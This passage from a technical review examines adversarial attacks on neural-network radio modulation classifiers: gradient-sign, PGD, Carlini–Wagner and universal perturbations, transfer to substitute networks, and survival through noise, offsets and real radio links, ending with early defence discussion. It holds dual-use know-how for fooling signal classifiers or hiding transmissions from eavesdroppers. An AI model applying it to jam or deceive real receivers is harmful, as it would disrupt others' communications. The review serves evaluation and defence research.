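One possible explanation is a scaling error. The formula that Flowers and colleagues use for ε assumes an energy of 1 per symbol, but the stored windows of RML2016.10a have much less. If the perturbation and noise were added to unscaled windows, both were stronger relative to the signal than stated, by 12 dB if each window has unit energy and by 33 dB if its magnitudes sum to 1. Alternatively, the added noise may have differed from the noise the network trained on. A scaling error would shift both curves by the same amount, so the 8 dB gap is more trustworthy than the −10 dB threshold. The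 rfml example passes 8 samples per symbol to its attack function, so its −10 dB figure should also be checked by measuring the power of the windows and of the perturbation and taking the ratio.

Sadeghi and Larsson also compared an attack with noise that had the same mean as the data and the same power as the perturbation. For this test they used a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern added to every window. It halved VT-CNN2's accuracy at a PSR of −10 dB and did considerably more damage than the noise. A pattern tailored to each window should do even more damage, so Flowers and colleagues' result isn't the only evidence that attacks have a large advantage over noise.

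Lin and colleagues tested 2,000 windows at each SNR level. At SNRs of 10 and −8 dB, accuracy under the white-box attacks fell quickly as ε grew, then more slowly, and then levelled off. They report a 50% drop at ε = 0.001. From a clean accuracy of around 80%, that leaves about 30% if they mean percentage points, or about 40% if they mean a relative drop. They don't say clearly which of their four attacks caused it. The PSR is also unknown without an input scale, so the result confirms that the classifier is fragile, but we can't tell from it how much power an attacker needs.

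### Why the curve starts steeply and then flattens

Each window has a threshold, the ε at which its label first changes. At each ε, the accuracy curve shows how many windows have higher thresholds, so its shape depends on how the thresholds are spread.

In the two-class example from the discussion of confidence, the logit gap shrinks by about 87 for each unit of ε (256 values times a mean absolute gradient of 0.34). If every window had that slope and unit power, the thresholds would be as follows.

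| Clean confidence | Logit gap | ε at which the label flips | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.005 | −44 dB |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.016 | −33 dB |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.025 | −29 dB |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.053 | −23 dB |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 0.079 | −19 dB |

By ε = 0.025, the classifier mislabels every window that started below 90% confidence. On RML2016.10a these include most of the near ties between 16-QAM and 64-QAM, so accuracy falls steeply at first. Raising ε to 0.05 adds only the windows that started between 90% and just under 99%. In a real network the slope also differs between windows, and those with gentle slopes stay correctly classified at larger ε.

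The shape of an accuracy curve depends on the choice of horizontal axis. Between −44 and −33 dB, ε rises by only 0.011, so a curve that drops immediately on a linear ε axis starts with a long, nearly flat stretch on a decibel axis. Lin and colleagues plot against ε, while Flowers and colleagues, like Sadeghi and Larsson, plot against power ratios, so the shapes of their curves aren't directly comparable.

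At larger ε, the single step overshoots on some windows and their margins increase again, as in the 16-QAM sweep. When some windows are classified correctly again while others become misclassified, the accuracy curve flattens and can even rise.

A rising curve doesn't mean that the classifier resists strong perturbations better than weak ones, because an attacker with a limit of ε can use a smaller perturbation. The remedy is to count a window as failed at ε if it fails at that setting or any smaller one in the sweep. The curve then can't rise, and the change requires no extra computation.

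Accuracy can fall below chance, even to zero, because an attacker steers windows away from the right answer, which random guessing doesn't do. When a curve settles near chance, the network may be giving every heavily perturbed window the same label, which is right for one window in 11. That could explain the 9.2% in the rfml example, and a confusion matrix would show whether it does.

### Longer windows

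Two networks' accuracy curves can also cross, as they did when Flowers and colleagues compared windows of 128, 256 and 512 samples. RML2016.10a only has 128-sample windows, so they generated their own BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM signals at SNRs from 0 to 20 dB, with carrier-frequency errors of up to 1% of the sample rate.

The 512-sample network was the most accurate without an attack, but it lost its lead almost immediately, at a PSR of about −55 dB. At that level the perturbation has less than 1/300,000 of the signal's power, so it can only flip windows whose top two classes had nearly equal scores. Either the networks with the two longest inputs were almost equally accurate from the start, or the 512-sample network had many such near ties. The networks' accuracy ranking reversed completely only above −15 dB.

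A window four times as long gives the attacker four times as many values to change, but it also contains four times the signal energy, which is why the 512-sample network is more accurate on clean data. The choice of window length for a hostile environment therefore also depends on how strong a perturbation to expect.

### Iterative and minimum-size attacks

The worst-case accuracy at a given ε is the share of windows that keep their correct label under every perturbation within that limit. A one-step attack tries only one perturbation per window. Success shows that the window is vulnerable, but after a failure another perturbation may still work. Measured accuracy is therefore equal to or higher than worst-case accuracy, and the size of the gap is unknown without testing stronger attacks.

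In Lin and colleagues' white-box tests, three iterative attacks (PGD, BIM and MIM) lowered accuracy about 10 percentage points more than the one-step attack did, averaged over 11 SNR levels. MIM, the momentum iterative method, averages the gradient over successive steps and was slightly stronger than the other two.

The gap can be much larger than that. Sadhukhan, Shankar and Kalyani (2024), in *Golden Ratio Search*, attacked five networks on RML2018.01a, a later dataset with 24 modulations and 1,024 samples per window, at an SNR of 10 dB. The limit for the one-step attack and PGD was ε = 0.05. The last column shows their own attack, which searches in the direction of each wrong class for the smallest step that causes a misclassification, up to a maximum size.

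| Network | One step | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Smallest-step search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCNet | 17.9% | 16.2% | 14.7% | 13.0% |
| Lightweight | 32.2% | 30.4% | 29.9% | 23.4% |
| LResNet | 33.2% | 31.6% | 33.0% | 24.1% |
| RMLResNet | 45.4% | 17.1% | 6.6% | 28.0% |
| RBLResNet (binary weights) | 49.9% | 61.7% | 70.2% | 47.5% |

PGD gains less than two points over a single step on MCNet, Lightweight and LResNet, but 28 points on RMLResNet. A tester who ran only the one-step attack would call RMLResNet the most robust of the four networks with ordinary weights, although it is almost as weak as MCNet under PGD. PGD is also quick to run. On RMLResNet, a batch took 0.4 seconds with PGD, compared with 0.04 seconds with one step and 19 seconds with Carlini–Wagner.

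The smallest-step search beats PGD on the first three networks, probably because it tries every target class. But it moves in a straight line from the clean window, which isn't enough on RMLResNet. PGD's large gain there suggests that this network's loss surface bends sharply within the limit.

Sadhukhan and colleagues don't give a PSR, but it can be estimated from the largest change to any value, which they report as a fraction of the window's largest value. For ε = 0.05 this fraction averages 0.0358, so the peak is around 1.4. The PSR would be −29 dB if I and Q were always at that peak, so the true figure must be higher. If the windows have unit power, which is consistent with a peak of 1.4, the PSR is −23 dB.

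In the same measurement, the Carlini–Wagner attack's largest change averaged about 31% of the peak, nearly nine times the one-step attack's. The Carlini–Wagner column therefore isn't a result for ε = 0.05, and the 6.6% on RMLResNet can't serve as an estimate of worst-case accuracy at that limit. The attack limits total energy and may concentrate it in a few samples, so the two attacks could differ less in total power than in their largest changes.

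The search attack's printed algorithm also doesn't match its reported results. The algorithm caps the L2 norm at 0.05, so a typical change across 2,048 values would be about 0.001. With a peak of about 1.4, the reported changes are between 0.042 and 0.052, about 40 times larger and close to those of a sign step. The code presumably scales a sign pattern instead.

### Checking that the stronger attack is strong

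An iterative attack with poor settings can be weaker than a single-step attack, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. The first check is whether the attack can reach its perturbation limit. Dong and colleagues attacked a network with convolutional and recurrent layers at limits from 0.025 to 0.1. Their PGD attack took 10 steps of 0.001 from a random start of at most 0.03, so at the 0.1 limit it could not move any value by more than 0.04. Their BIM attack took 10 steps of 0.004 at that limit, which gave it the same maximum.

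A perturbation of 0.04 has at least 8 dB less power than one of 0.1. On a graph with ε on the horizontal axis, those PGD and BIM results are plotted too far to the right, and comparing them with the one-step attack, which does use the full 0.1, means comparing perturbations of different sizes.

Steps can also be too large. Sadhukhan and colleagues' PGD used a step equal to the whole limit, so each iteration moves most values to an edge of the allowed range or back to the middle, and cannot make fine corrections. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* avoids both problems by using 10 steps, each a quarter of the limit.

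Studies of minimum-size attacks should report how large the perturbations had to be. Without a cap on size, a working attack of this type eventually fools nearly any classifier, so accuracy alone is not very informative. Sadeghi and Larsson addressed this well by plotting accuracy against the largest allowed PNR. At all three SNR levels they tried, VT-CNN2 got every window wrong once the perturbation could be about as strong as the noise. That corresponds to a PSR of −10 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, and would be −18 dB at an SNR of 18 dB. Accuracy had already dropped substantially when the perturbation was ten or more times weaker than the noise. These conversions assume the dataset's SNR labels are correct, but Sathyanarayanan showed that they are wrong at most levels.

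Sadhukhan and colleagues repeated this bisection attack on their five networks. Its results were within 0.6 points of those from their own search on every network, so the finding doesn't depend on the details of the search.

In 2026, Hwang and colleagues compared attacks with unrelated budgets. They ran the one-step attack, Carlini–Wagner, and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear and moves the input toward the nearest decision boundary.

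| Attack on VT-CNN2, all SNRs | Setting | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 54.0% |
| One gradient-sign step | ε = 0.005, inputs scaled to 0–1 | 17.6% |
| DeepFool | up to 50 steps, no stated size limit | 10.8% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 30 steps, weight of 0.0001 on misclassification | 29.4% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that DeepFool is the strongest of the three attacks, but it had no power limit, and they don't report how much power it used. Some of the remaining 10.8% accuracy may not come from robust windows. DeepFool in its original form pushes a window away from the label the network gives it, so it can push a misclassified window to the correct label.

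The Carlini–Wagner result is almost certainly an artefact of the attack's settings, because an attack regarded as one of the strongest available shouldn't do worse than a single gradient step. The attack minimises the perturbation's squared size plus a weighted penalty for staying correctly classified. With a weight of 0.0001, the penalty has little effect, so the attack mostly keeps the perturbation small instead of changing the label. Standard practice is to search for a suitable weight, and 30 steps is also a short run.

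Hwang and colleagues don't say how they scaled the inputs to the 0–1 range, and the relative power of the one-step attack in this test depends on it. If they scaled each window separately, a signal of constant magnitude would have an amplitude of 0.5, and ε = 0.005 would be a PSR of −37 dB. If they used one range for the whole dataset, the loudest windows would set it and the others would be compressed, so the same ε would give those a higher PSR.

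Usama and colleagues attacked nine kinds of classifier, including support vector machines and decision trees, but computed their Carlini–Wagner perturbations only for a neural network with four hidden layers. They tested the other eight on the same perturbed signals, and all nine lost accuracy. For the other eight, the measured accuracy is a loose upper bound on accuracy under attack, since an attack designed for each classifier would presumably lower it further.

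An evaluation can combine several attacks by counting a window as failed if any of them succeeds on it at a given limit. The resulting accuracy can't exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack, and it is often lower because different attacks break different windows. AutoAttack, one of the attacks in the JiT study, combines four methods for this purpose.

### When hidden gradients make a weak classifier look robust

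The accuracy curve can understate a classifier's vulnerability if the attack has no useful gradient to follow. Suppose a receiver rounds every I and Q value to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the window. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the computed gradient is zero, the attack changes nothing, and accuracy stays at its clean value for every epsilon. The network itself is still as vulnerable as before, and an attacker who leaves the rounding step out of the gradient computation could find perturbations large enough to remain after rounding.

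RBLResNet, in Sadhukhan and colleagues' results, may be a milder case. It is the only one of the five models on which the order of attacks is reversed, with 49.9% accuracy after one step, 61.7% under PGD and 70.2% under Carlini–Wagner. Binarising a network reduces its numbers to two values, which is a form of rounding, and such networks usually train with a smooth stand-in for the true gradient. An attacker who uses the same stand-in follows the slope of a slightly different function. The higher accuracy under PGD and Carlini–Wagner may therefore not be evidence of the inherent robustness that Sadhukhan and colleagues attribute to binarised networks.

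Lin and colleagues' black-box tests, which took gradients from a substitute network, show what that can look like. Iterating no longer had an advantage, and at an SNR of 10 dB and larger perturbations, the single-step attack did better than PGD and BIM, whose many small steps had been fitted to the substitute rather than the target. If a single step also does better in a white-box test, that is a reason to suspect the gradients.

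PGD's oversized steps may also have weakened the attack on the binary network, RBLResNet. They can't fully explain its weakness, because the same steps worked very well on RMLResNet and Carlini–Wagner did even worse than PGD on RBLResNet. The 47.5% under the smallest-step search is therefore best read as an upper bound on RBLResNet's worst-case accuracy, which could be well below that.

Attacks that don't use gradients can resolve such cases. The JiT study includes NES (natural evolution strategies), which adds random patterns to the window, measures how the network's output changes, and uses those changes to estimate a direction for the attack. Its version uses 30 patterns at a time for 50 rounds. AutoAttack includes Square, which relies on random search. If either of them beats PGD on a network whose gradients the tester knows, PGD overestimated the network's accuracy under attack. Another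 test that takes little computation would be to make perturbations for an ordinary network such as RMLResNet and try them on the binary one.

### Do newer networks degrade less?

Most of the early curves are for VT-CNN2, a design from 2016. Newer networks are more accurate on clean signals, but there is little sign so far that they are harder to fool.

In November 2026, Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic tested a convolutional network with residual blocks on windows of 1,024 samples at high SNR. Without an attack, the network labelled every test window correctly. Under PGD with ε = 0.1, its accuracy fell to about 33%, where guessing among the six classes would give 17%. They don't specify the normalisation, but if the windows had unit power, the PSR was −17 dB.

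The six classes were 4ASK, 8PAM, 16PSK, a form of 32-QAM, 2FSK and OFDM, a multi-carrier waveform. They include no easily confused pair like 16-QAM and 64-QAM, and the network told them apart perfectly on clean signals. The early drop in accuracy therefore can't be blamed on modulations that the network confuses anyway, as much of it might be on RML2016.10a.

Transformers, which compare all parts of a signal with one another through a mechanism called attention, can also be fooled. *Vision Transformer with Adversarial Indicator Token against Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) describes transformer-based modulation classifiers as vulnerable and presents a defence. *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) reports that PGD fools a transformer. Both findings are expected, since attention is differentiable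 and an attacker can compute the gradient through it as through any other layer.

It is harder to tell whether newer designs lose accuracy more slowly, because that requires curves for an old and a new network on the same windows at the same PSR. Sadhukhan and colleagues' results come closest to this comparison. At one ε, accuracy after a single step ranges from 17.9% for MCNet to 49.9% for RBLResNet, so architecture clearly makes a difference. But they list no clean accuracies beside these figures, so the results don't show how far each network's accuracy fell. They do mention that LResNet has the highest clean accuracy of the four ordinary networks, yet its accuracy falls to 24.1% under their strongest attack on it, below RMLResNet's 28.0% under the same attack.

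Accuracies from different papers are not comparable. VT-CNN2 keeps 31% accuracy at SNRs of 0 dB and above in Hwang and colleagues' test, and Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic's residual network keeps 33%. The first figure is for a one-step attack with 11 classes, at a PSR that could be as low as −37 dB. The second is for PGD with six classes, at perhaps −17 dB. If those power estimates are right, the newer residual network withstood a much stronger perturbation, but both estimates rest on guesses about normalisation, and six well-separated classes are an easier problem.

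## Testing whether the effect survives a radio channel

Ahmed and colleagues' two high-confidence signals, like the accuracy curves above, come from perturbations added directly to the classifier's input. An attacker with direct access knows the network's weights and the exact waveform in the window, aligns the perturbation with that window sample by sample, and doesn't have to send it through a channel. An attacker who transmits the perturbation by radio may have none of these advantages.

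How many of the classifier's errors remain after the signal passes through a radio channel depends on which device sends the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues use "self protect" for the case where a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to hide the modulation from an eavesdropper. The transmitter has access to its own waveform, and the signal and perturbation travel through the same channel together. In "cover", a separate device sends the perturbation, which reaches the classifier with its own delay, strength and phase. A hostile jammer faces the same difficulties as a cover device.

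### Noise after the perturbation

Flowers and colleagues simulated self-protect transmissions for BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM. They generated new signals, added one-step gradient-sign perturbations and passed the perturbed signals through a noisy channel. They then fed the received signals to both their VT-CNN2-type classifier and an ordinary receiver that decoded the bits. The signals had a known energy per symbol, so the doubts about scaling in the same paper's RML2016.10a curves shouldn't affect the PSRs here.

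With BPSK and a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with a strong, clean signal mislabels nearly every window. At an SNR of 10 dB per symbol, the attack still succeeds on 80% of windows. If the paper defines noise in the textbook way, that SNR is only about 1 dB per sample at 8 samples per symbol, so the noise has five times the perturbation's power.

The paper concludes that noise weakens the attack for three of the four modulations, but its statements about 16-QAM conflict. The effect is clear for BPSK and smaller for 8PSK. One passage reports no such effect for 16-QAM and adds that the unperturbed signals also become slightly easier to classify around 10 dB. According to a later passage, weak perturbations of 16-QAM lose their effect as the SNR falls. The count reaches three only if 16-QAM is included, so it is safer to count only BPSK and 8PSK.

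Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, simulated a separate attacker whose path to the classifier adds noise, using VT-CNN2 and the cleanest windows of RML2016.10a. With a gradient-sign perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB and added noise 10 dB below the signal, accuracy was about 40%. At a PSR of −5 dB, with noise as strong as the signal, it was about 20%, though noise that strong lowers accuracy by itself. Sadeghi and Larsson searched for the smallest effective perturbation and reduced accuracy to 0% at a PSR of −10 dB, but their perturbation reached the classifier unaltered.

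### Errors in frequency and timing

An eavesdropper must find a signal before classifying it, and its estimates of the centre frequency and start time are never exact. Flowers and colleagues tested frequency errors on a network trained to tolerate offsets of up to 1% of the sample rate. An offset of 0.1% raised accuracy under attack by about 10 percentage points at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB.

A carrier frequency offset of 0.1% of the sample rate rotates the constellation by 46 degrees over 128 samples. In a self-protect transmission, the perturbation rotates with the signal, so the PSR and the alignment between signal and perturbation don't change. But the attacker computed the gradient signs for the unrotated window, and the rotated window has a different gradient. The rotation itself has little effect on the network because its training data included rotated signals.

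To test timing, they shifted the start of the classifier's window while keeping the signal and perturbation aligned. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples (half a symbol) raised accuracy by 20 points. Shifts beyond eight samples weakened the attack little further. The same shifts hardly affected accuracy on unperturbed signals.

Zhang and colleagues tested the harder case of a separate attacker, where the perturbation is shifted in time relative to the signal. On RML2016.10a, most of the drop in the attack's effectiveness came within the first few samples of shift, and the drop levelled off after about ten. At that point, a perturbation with ε = 0.001 did no more damage than Gaussian noise of the same power, while larger perturbations kept more of their advantage over noise.

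Their measurements also help determine the scale of RML2016.10a, which the dataset's description leaves unclear. In their tests, ε = 0.002 corresponds to a PSR of about −10 dB, and the I and Q values of a 64-QAM window they plot lie mostly within ±0.01. If each window had unit energy, typical values would be about 0.06. The magnitudes in each stored window therefore seem to sum to roughly 1. Halving ε to 0.001 lowers the PSR to about −16 dB. If Lin and colleagues used the stored windows without rescaling them, their "visually indistinguishable" perturbation had about a fortieth of the signal's power.

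A perturbation can still work when it covers only part of the window. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier that tells Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G signals apart using 512 samples. When they removed 300 samples of the perturbation, the rest still did more damage than noise of equivalent power. On RML2016.10a, the effect shrank almost in proportion to the number of missing samples.

### What the intended receiver pays

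A transmitter that hides its modulation must still get its message through. Flowers and colleagues measured how much the perturbation degraded communication, using either the bit error rate or the extra signal power needed to restore the bit error rate to its unperturbed level.

| Modulation | PSR | Effect on the eavesdropper | Cost to the intended receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | −8 dB | Nearly always wrong at high SNR, 20% correct at 10 dB | About 2 dB more signal power |
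| BPSK | −4 dB | About 0% correct | About 4 dB more signal power |
| QPSK | not stated | Under 20% correct | 4 dB more signal power |
| 8PSK | −8 dB or stronger | Under 20% correct is possible | Bit errors even without noise |
| 16-QAM | −4 dB | Often harmed less than the receiver | About 16% of bits wrong without noise |
| 16-QAM | 0 dB | Often harmed less than the receiver | About 25% of bits wrong without noise |

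An extra 2 dB is 58% more power, and an extra 4 dB is two and a half times the original power. If these figures count only the signal, the perturbation adds another 0.6 dB at a PSR of −8 dB and 1.5 dB at −4 dB. At SNRs above 15 dB, BPSK has so much margin that even a PSR of −4 dB has no noticeable effect on its bit errors.

The 8PSK result agrees with simple geometry. With unit power and no noise, a gradient-sign perturbation can first push an 8PSK symbol across the boundary to its neighbour at a PSR of about −8 dB, whereas a QPSK symbol first crosses at 0 dB. To bring the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% on 8PSK, the transmitter would need error-correcting codes, which reduce the data rate.

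For 16-QAM, strong perturbations hide the modulation less well than turning down the transmit power. At the same bit error rate, the eavesdropper classifies the strongly perturbed signal more accurately than an unperturbed one. Weaker perturbations do work when the eavesdropper receives the signal with little noise, for instance because it is nearby.

### One pattern for every window

A gradient-sign perturbation is specific to one window, so a separate attacker would have to receive the samples, run the network and transmit before the window ends. At 10 million samples per second, a 128-sample window lasts 12.8 microseconds. A universal, or input-independent, perturbation avoids this time limit because the attacker computes it in advance.

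Sadeghi and Larsson took a sample of windows, computed the normalised loss gradient for each and used principal component analysis to find the direction these gradients most shared. They then scaled that direction to the chosen power to produce the perturbation. It keeps the gradient's magnitudes, so it doesn't have the box shape of a sign perturbation. The computation took 0.3 seconds with 50 windows, while an older, less effective method took 20 to 30 seconds.

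The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know the waveform. At a PSR of −10 dB, the pattern only halves VT-CNN2's accuracy, while tailored perturbations reduce it to zero at an SNR of 10 dB. But timing matters little. When Sadeghi and Larsson shifted the pattern by a random number of samples, wrapping the end round to the beginning, it was nearly as destructive as before.

Zhang and colleagues dispute this, writing that the property fails for shifts of a fraction of a window. However, their shift experiments use perturbations made for individual windows. If a transmitter repeats a 128-sample pattern without a break, any delay is equivalent to the circular shift that Sadeghi and Larsson tested, so their result is the better guide. That result depends on which windows were used to make the pattern, so *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal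 Classification* (2025) draws 50 new windows for each of ten runs and averages the results.

An attacker can also use one pattern per modulation, a middle ground between a single universal pattern and a separate one for each window. This is practical for a transmitter, which knows which modulation it is sending. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) compared the three approaches on a 24-class classifier. The modulation-specific patterns beat the universal one at every step, and at small sizes they even beat PGD, which adapts to each window. That last result has more to do with the PGD settings than with the patterns, because an attack that adapts to each window could always use the pattern for that window's modulation.

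Sandler and colleagues simulated noise added after the perturbation. Enough noise eliminated the effect of the simpler patterns, both universal and modulation-specific, but PGD still lowered accuracy when the noise was as strong as the perturbation.

### When the attacker has a different network

An attacker without the classifier's weights can train a substitute, compute the perturbation on that and hope that it also fools the original. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers with progressively less knowledge. Their target was a recurrent version of the Wi-Fi, LTE and 5G classifier, which is about 91% accurate without an attack, compared with 33% for guessing. The table shows its accuracy under attack.

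| What the substitute shares with the target | One gradient-sign step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 12.8% | 8.1% |
| The full design, but a different random start to training | 19.7% | 38.4% |
| The layers, but not their sizes | 34.8% | 61.9% |
| The type of network, but not the number of layers | 35.6% | 58.0% |
| Nothing (convolutional instead of recurrent) | 48.4% | 77.0% |

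The gradient-sign perturbation had a PSR of −12.1 dB in every row. DeepFool sets its own perturbation size, and its PSR in the last row was only −20 dB, which explains some of its weakness there. But changing only the random start raised accuracy under DeepFool from 8% to 38%, even though DeepFool used slightly more power. The same happened with VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a at an SNR of 16 dB, where accuracy under DeepFool rose from 17.3% with the true weights to 43.7% with a different random start, at nearly equal power.

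DeepFool stops at the decision boundary of the attacker's network, so it fails if the target's boundary is slightly further away. A fixed-size step that overshoots the boundary leaves a margin for this error. Flowers and colleagues expect minimum-size perturbations to fail over the air for much the same reason, since the attacker can't predict how the channel will change them.

Transfer is also poor when the two networks read different versions of the signal. Sahay, Brinton and Love (2021), in *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, trained some networks on I/Q samples and others on the signal's frequency spectrum. They used four modulations that are easy to tell apart. A perturbation at a PSR of −13 dB cut a convolutional network's accuracy on I/Q samples from 99% to 39%. The same perturbation left the frequency version of that network at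 89.5%. (They call the attack FGSM, but it steps along the gradient itself, without taking signs.)

This protection isn't dependable. On RML2018.01a at a PNR of 10 dB, an attack on the I/Q version of a network with convolutional and recurrent layers reduced that version's accuracy to 26% and the frequency version's to 40%. Sahay and colleagues let every perturbation arrive unchanged, so their figures reflect only the effect of transfer.

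Sadeghi and Larsson's attack transferred much better. They made their universal pattern on a fully connected network, shifted it at random, and found it about as effective on VT-CNN2 as a pattern made with VT-CNN2's own weights. One plausible reason is that averaging over many windows keeps what most signals have in common and discards details specific to one network. Nobody has tested that explanation on the same networks as the tailored attacks, and the work on fading channels below includes a universal pattern that transferred badly.

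### What knowledge of the channel changes

A perturbation from a separate device arrives with a phase that its sender may not know. If the channel rotates it by θ relative to the signal, the rise in loss is, to first order, multiplied by roughly cos θ, because the cross terms between I and Q mostly cancel. About half the effect remains at 60 degrees and almost none at 90 degrees. At 180 degrees, the perturbation pushes the window towards the correct label. A self-protecting transmitter doesn't have this problem, because the channel rotates its signal and perturbation together.

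*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) simulated a separate attacker whose signal reaches VT-CNN2 through a fading channel. The attacker is ten times the reference distance away, with a path-loss exponent of 2.7, which is typical of cities. By the usual definition of that exponent, the perturbation arrives 27 dB weaker than it would at the reference distance, before fading and shadowing. At an SNR of 10 dB, the attack that Sadeghi and Larsson designed for direct access barely reduced accuracy, except at higher perturbation powers.

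An attacker who knows the channel exactly can adjust the perturbation for it. Cancelling the channel works badly because, when total power is fixed, most of it goes into the samples where reception is weakest, and little of the perturbation reaches the receiver. Concentrating power on the samples where the channel is strong lowered the classifier's accuracy much further. An untargeted version of this approach was the best attack at most power levels.

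Kim and colleagues then removed other kinds of knowledge from the attacker and found that, in their simulation, knowing the channel helped more than knowing the waveform. An attacker who knew the exact channel but not the waveform, and built a universal pattern from 40 earlier windows, beat every attacker who knew only the channel's statistics. At high power, this attacker even beat the channel-cancelling attacker, who knew both the channel and the waveform.

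The attack also weakened when the attacker did not know the network. When the universal pattern was built on a substitute with the same design but different training data, it did about as well as the other attacks that had only channel statistics. When the substitute had one extra hidden layer of 256 units, the pattern did no better at high power than the attack that ignored the channel. Sadeghi and Larsson's substitute differed far more from VT-CNN2, and attacks built on it still transferred well, but their test did not include a channel.

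A perturbation made for one receiver's channel had no effect on a second receiver with a different channel. Kim and colleagues could fool both with a single transmission only by designing it for both channels together, which an attacker can't do without knowing where the eavesdropper is.

The channel model probably exaggerates how much an attack weakens when it ignores the channel. The model gives each of the 128 samples its own gain, and if those gains are independent, as the notation suggests, the channel scrambles the perturbation within a single window. A real channel often stays nearly constant for that long, which would leave one unknown phase instead of 128. The simulation also assumes that the perturbation arrives perfectly synchronized with the signal, which makes the attack easier.

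### Tests with real radios

A paper with "over the air" in its title may report only simulated transmissions. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the channel-aware work, is also a simulation study.

In 2022, Sandler and colleagues broadcast such perturbations using radio hardware, and believed they were the first to do so. They placed two software-defined radios 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart and transmitted at 5 GHz. One set of signals came from the 24-class RadioML dataset, at SNRs above 25 dB. They generated the other set themselves so that they could count bit errors, and their classifier was over 99% accurate on that set in simulation.

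Accuracy over a 4-foot radio link was lower than in simulation, by 5.4 points on clean signals and 3.7 points on perturbed ones. If the channel had weakened the attack, accuracy on the perturbed signals would have risen. Increasing the distance from 4 to 16 feet weakened the received signal by 11.8 dB, about the loss expected in free space, but changed accuracy by less than a point on both clean and perturbed signals. Two transmitted controls, Gaussian noise of the same strength as the perturbation and a shuffled copy of the perturbation, reduced accuracy only slightly.

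At a PSR of −14 dB, the average bit error rate was less than one percentage point higher with the perturbation than with noise of equal power. The simulated decoder found the timing and phase by comparing the received signal with the transmitted one, which made decoding easier than in normal use.

In another test, one radio sent the perturbation while the other sent and received the signal on separate antennas, with random delays between the perturbation and the signal. The attack became only moderately less effective. This supports Sadeghi and Larsson's finding about shifts, but is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' finding that attacks perform poorly when they ignore the channel. One important difference is that Sandler and colleagues rotated the training signals by random phases while building their patterns, which they found crucial for real transmissions. Their short, unobstructed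 link was also a much easier channel for the attack than simulated fading.

A cable synchronised the two radios' clocks, so the experiment left out frequency offset, one of the impairments that matter most. In Flowers and colleagues' simulation, even a 0.1% offset weakened the attack by 10 points. Sandler and colleagues also attacked their own classifier, whose weights they knew, and didn't test the one-step gradient-sign perturbation.

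More recent work with a physical component addresses other problems. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) includes an LTE and 5G testbed with a jammer that transmits over the air, but the targets are programs that manage a mobile network. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) targets a modulation classifier, using a distortion caused by radio hardware as the trigger. The attacker has to plant that trigger in the training data, so the attack's success does not show whether a gradient-sign perturbation survives a channel.

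Other recent studies use only recorded or synthetic signals. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025) attacks an eavesdropper's classifier on a public dataset and includes a frequency filter, which real receivers have but most tests omit. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (October 2026) takes its signal windows from RML2018.01a, all at an SNR of 10 dB.

### From the laboratory to a deployed receiver

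The hardware result shows that a perturbation can survive a real 16-foot radio link when its designer has the classifier's weights, so these attacks are not limited to simulation. It doesn't give a success rate against a receiver in the field, where an attacker is unlikely to have the weights, a clock cable connected to the receiver or such a short range.

The separate losses can't be added up, because each simulation relaxes only one or two assumptions. Flowers and colleagues add noise and offsets but still give the attacker the true weights. Sahay and colleagues change the network but leave out the channel. Kim and colleagues come closest to relaxing everything, and their attacker achieved little when it had the wrong network and knew only the channel's statistics. Filters, amplifiers and digitisers in real equipment can weaken the perturbation further.

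The case is stronger for the self-protecting transmitter, which knows its waveform and doesn't need to know the channel's phase. With BPSK and known weights, a few decibels of extra power greatly reduce the eavesdropper's accuracy. The case for an outside jammer with an unknown target is much weaker and depends mostly on universal patterns.

None of these transmission tests reports softmax confidence. Noise and offsets change a window's logits even when its label stays wrong, so the 80 or 90% confidence that Ahmed and colleagues saw could rise or fall during transmission. Recording the logits at the receiver would show which happens and take little extra work. A more demanding test would use radios with independent clocks and a perturbation computed on a substitute network, measure the PSR at the classifier's input, and, as a control, send noise with the same power as the perturbation.

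## Detecting perturbed signals and training classifiers to resist them

The simplest defence is for the receiver to discard any label whose confidence is below a threshold, say 80%. This removes many ordinary errors, since noisy windows and near ties tend to get low confidence. But a gradient-sign perturbation can push a window so far past the decision boundary that the wrong label passes the threshold. In the earlier two-class example with ε = 0.05, a window that starts at 60% confidence ends with 98% in the wrong class, and one that starts at 90% ends with 90% in the wrong class. A window that starts at 99% keeps its correct label, but at 56%. An 80% threshold would accept the two wrong labels and discard the correct one.

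A 95% confidence threshold would catch one of the two errors, but it would also reject every clean window classified at 90%, so a detector needs evidence besides the top probability.

### Rejecting unfamiliar signals

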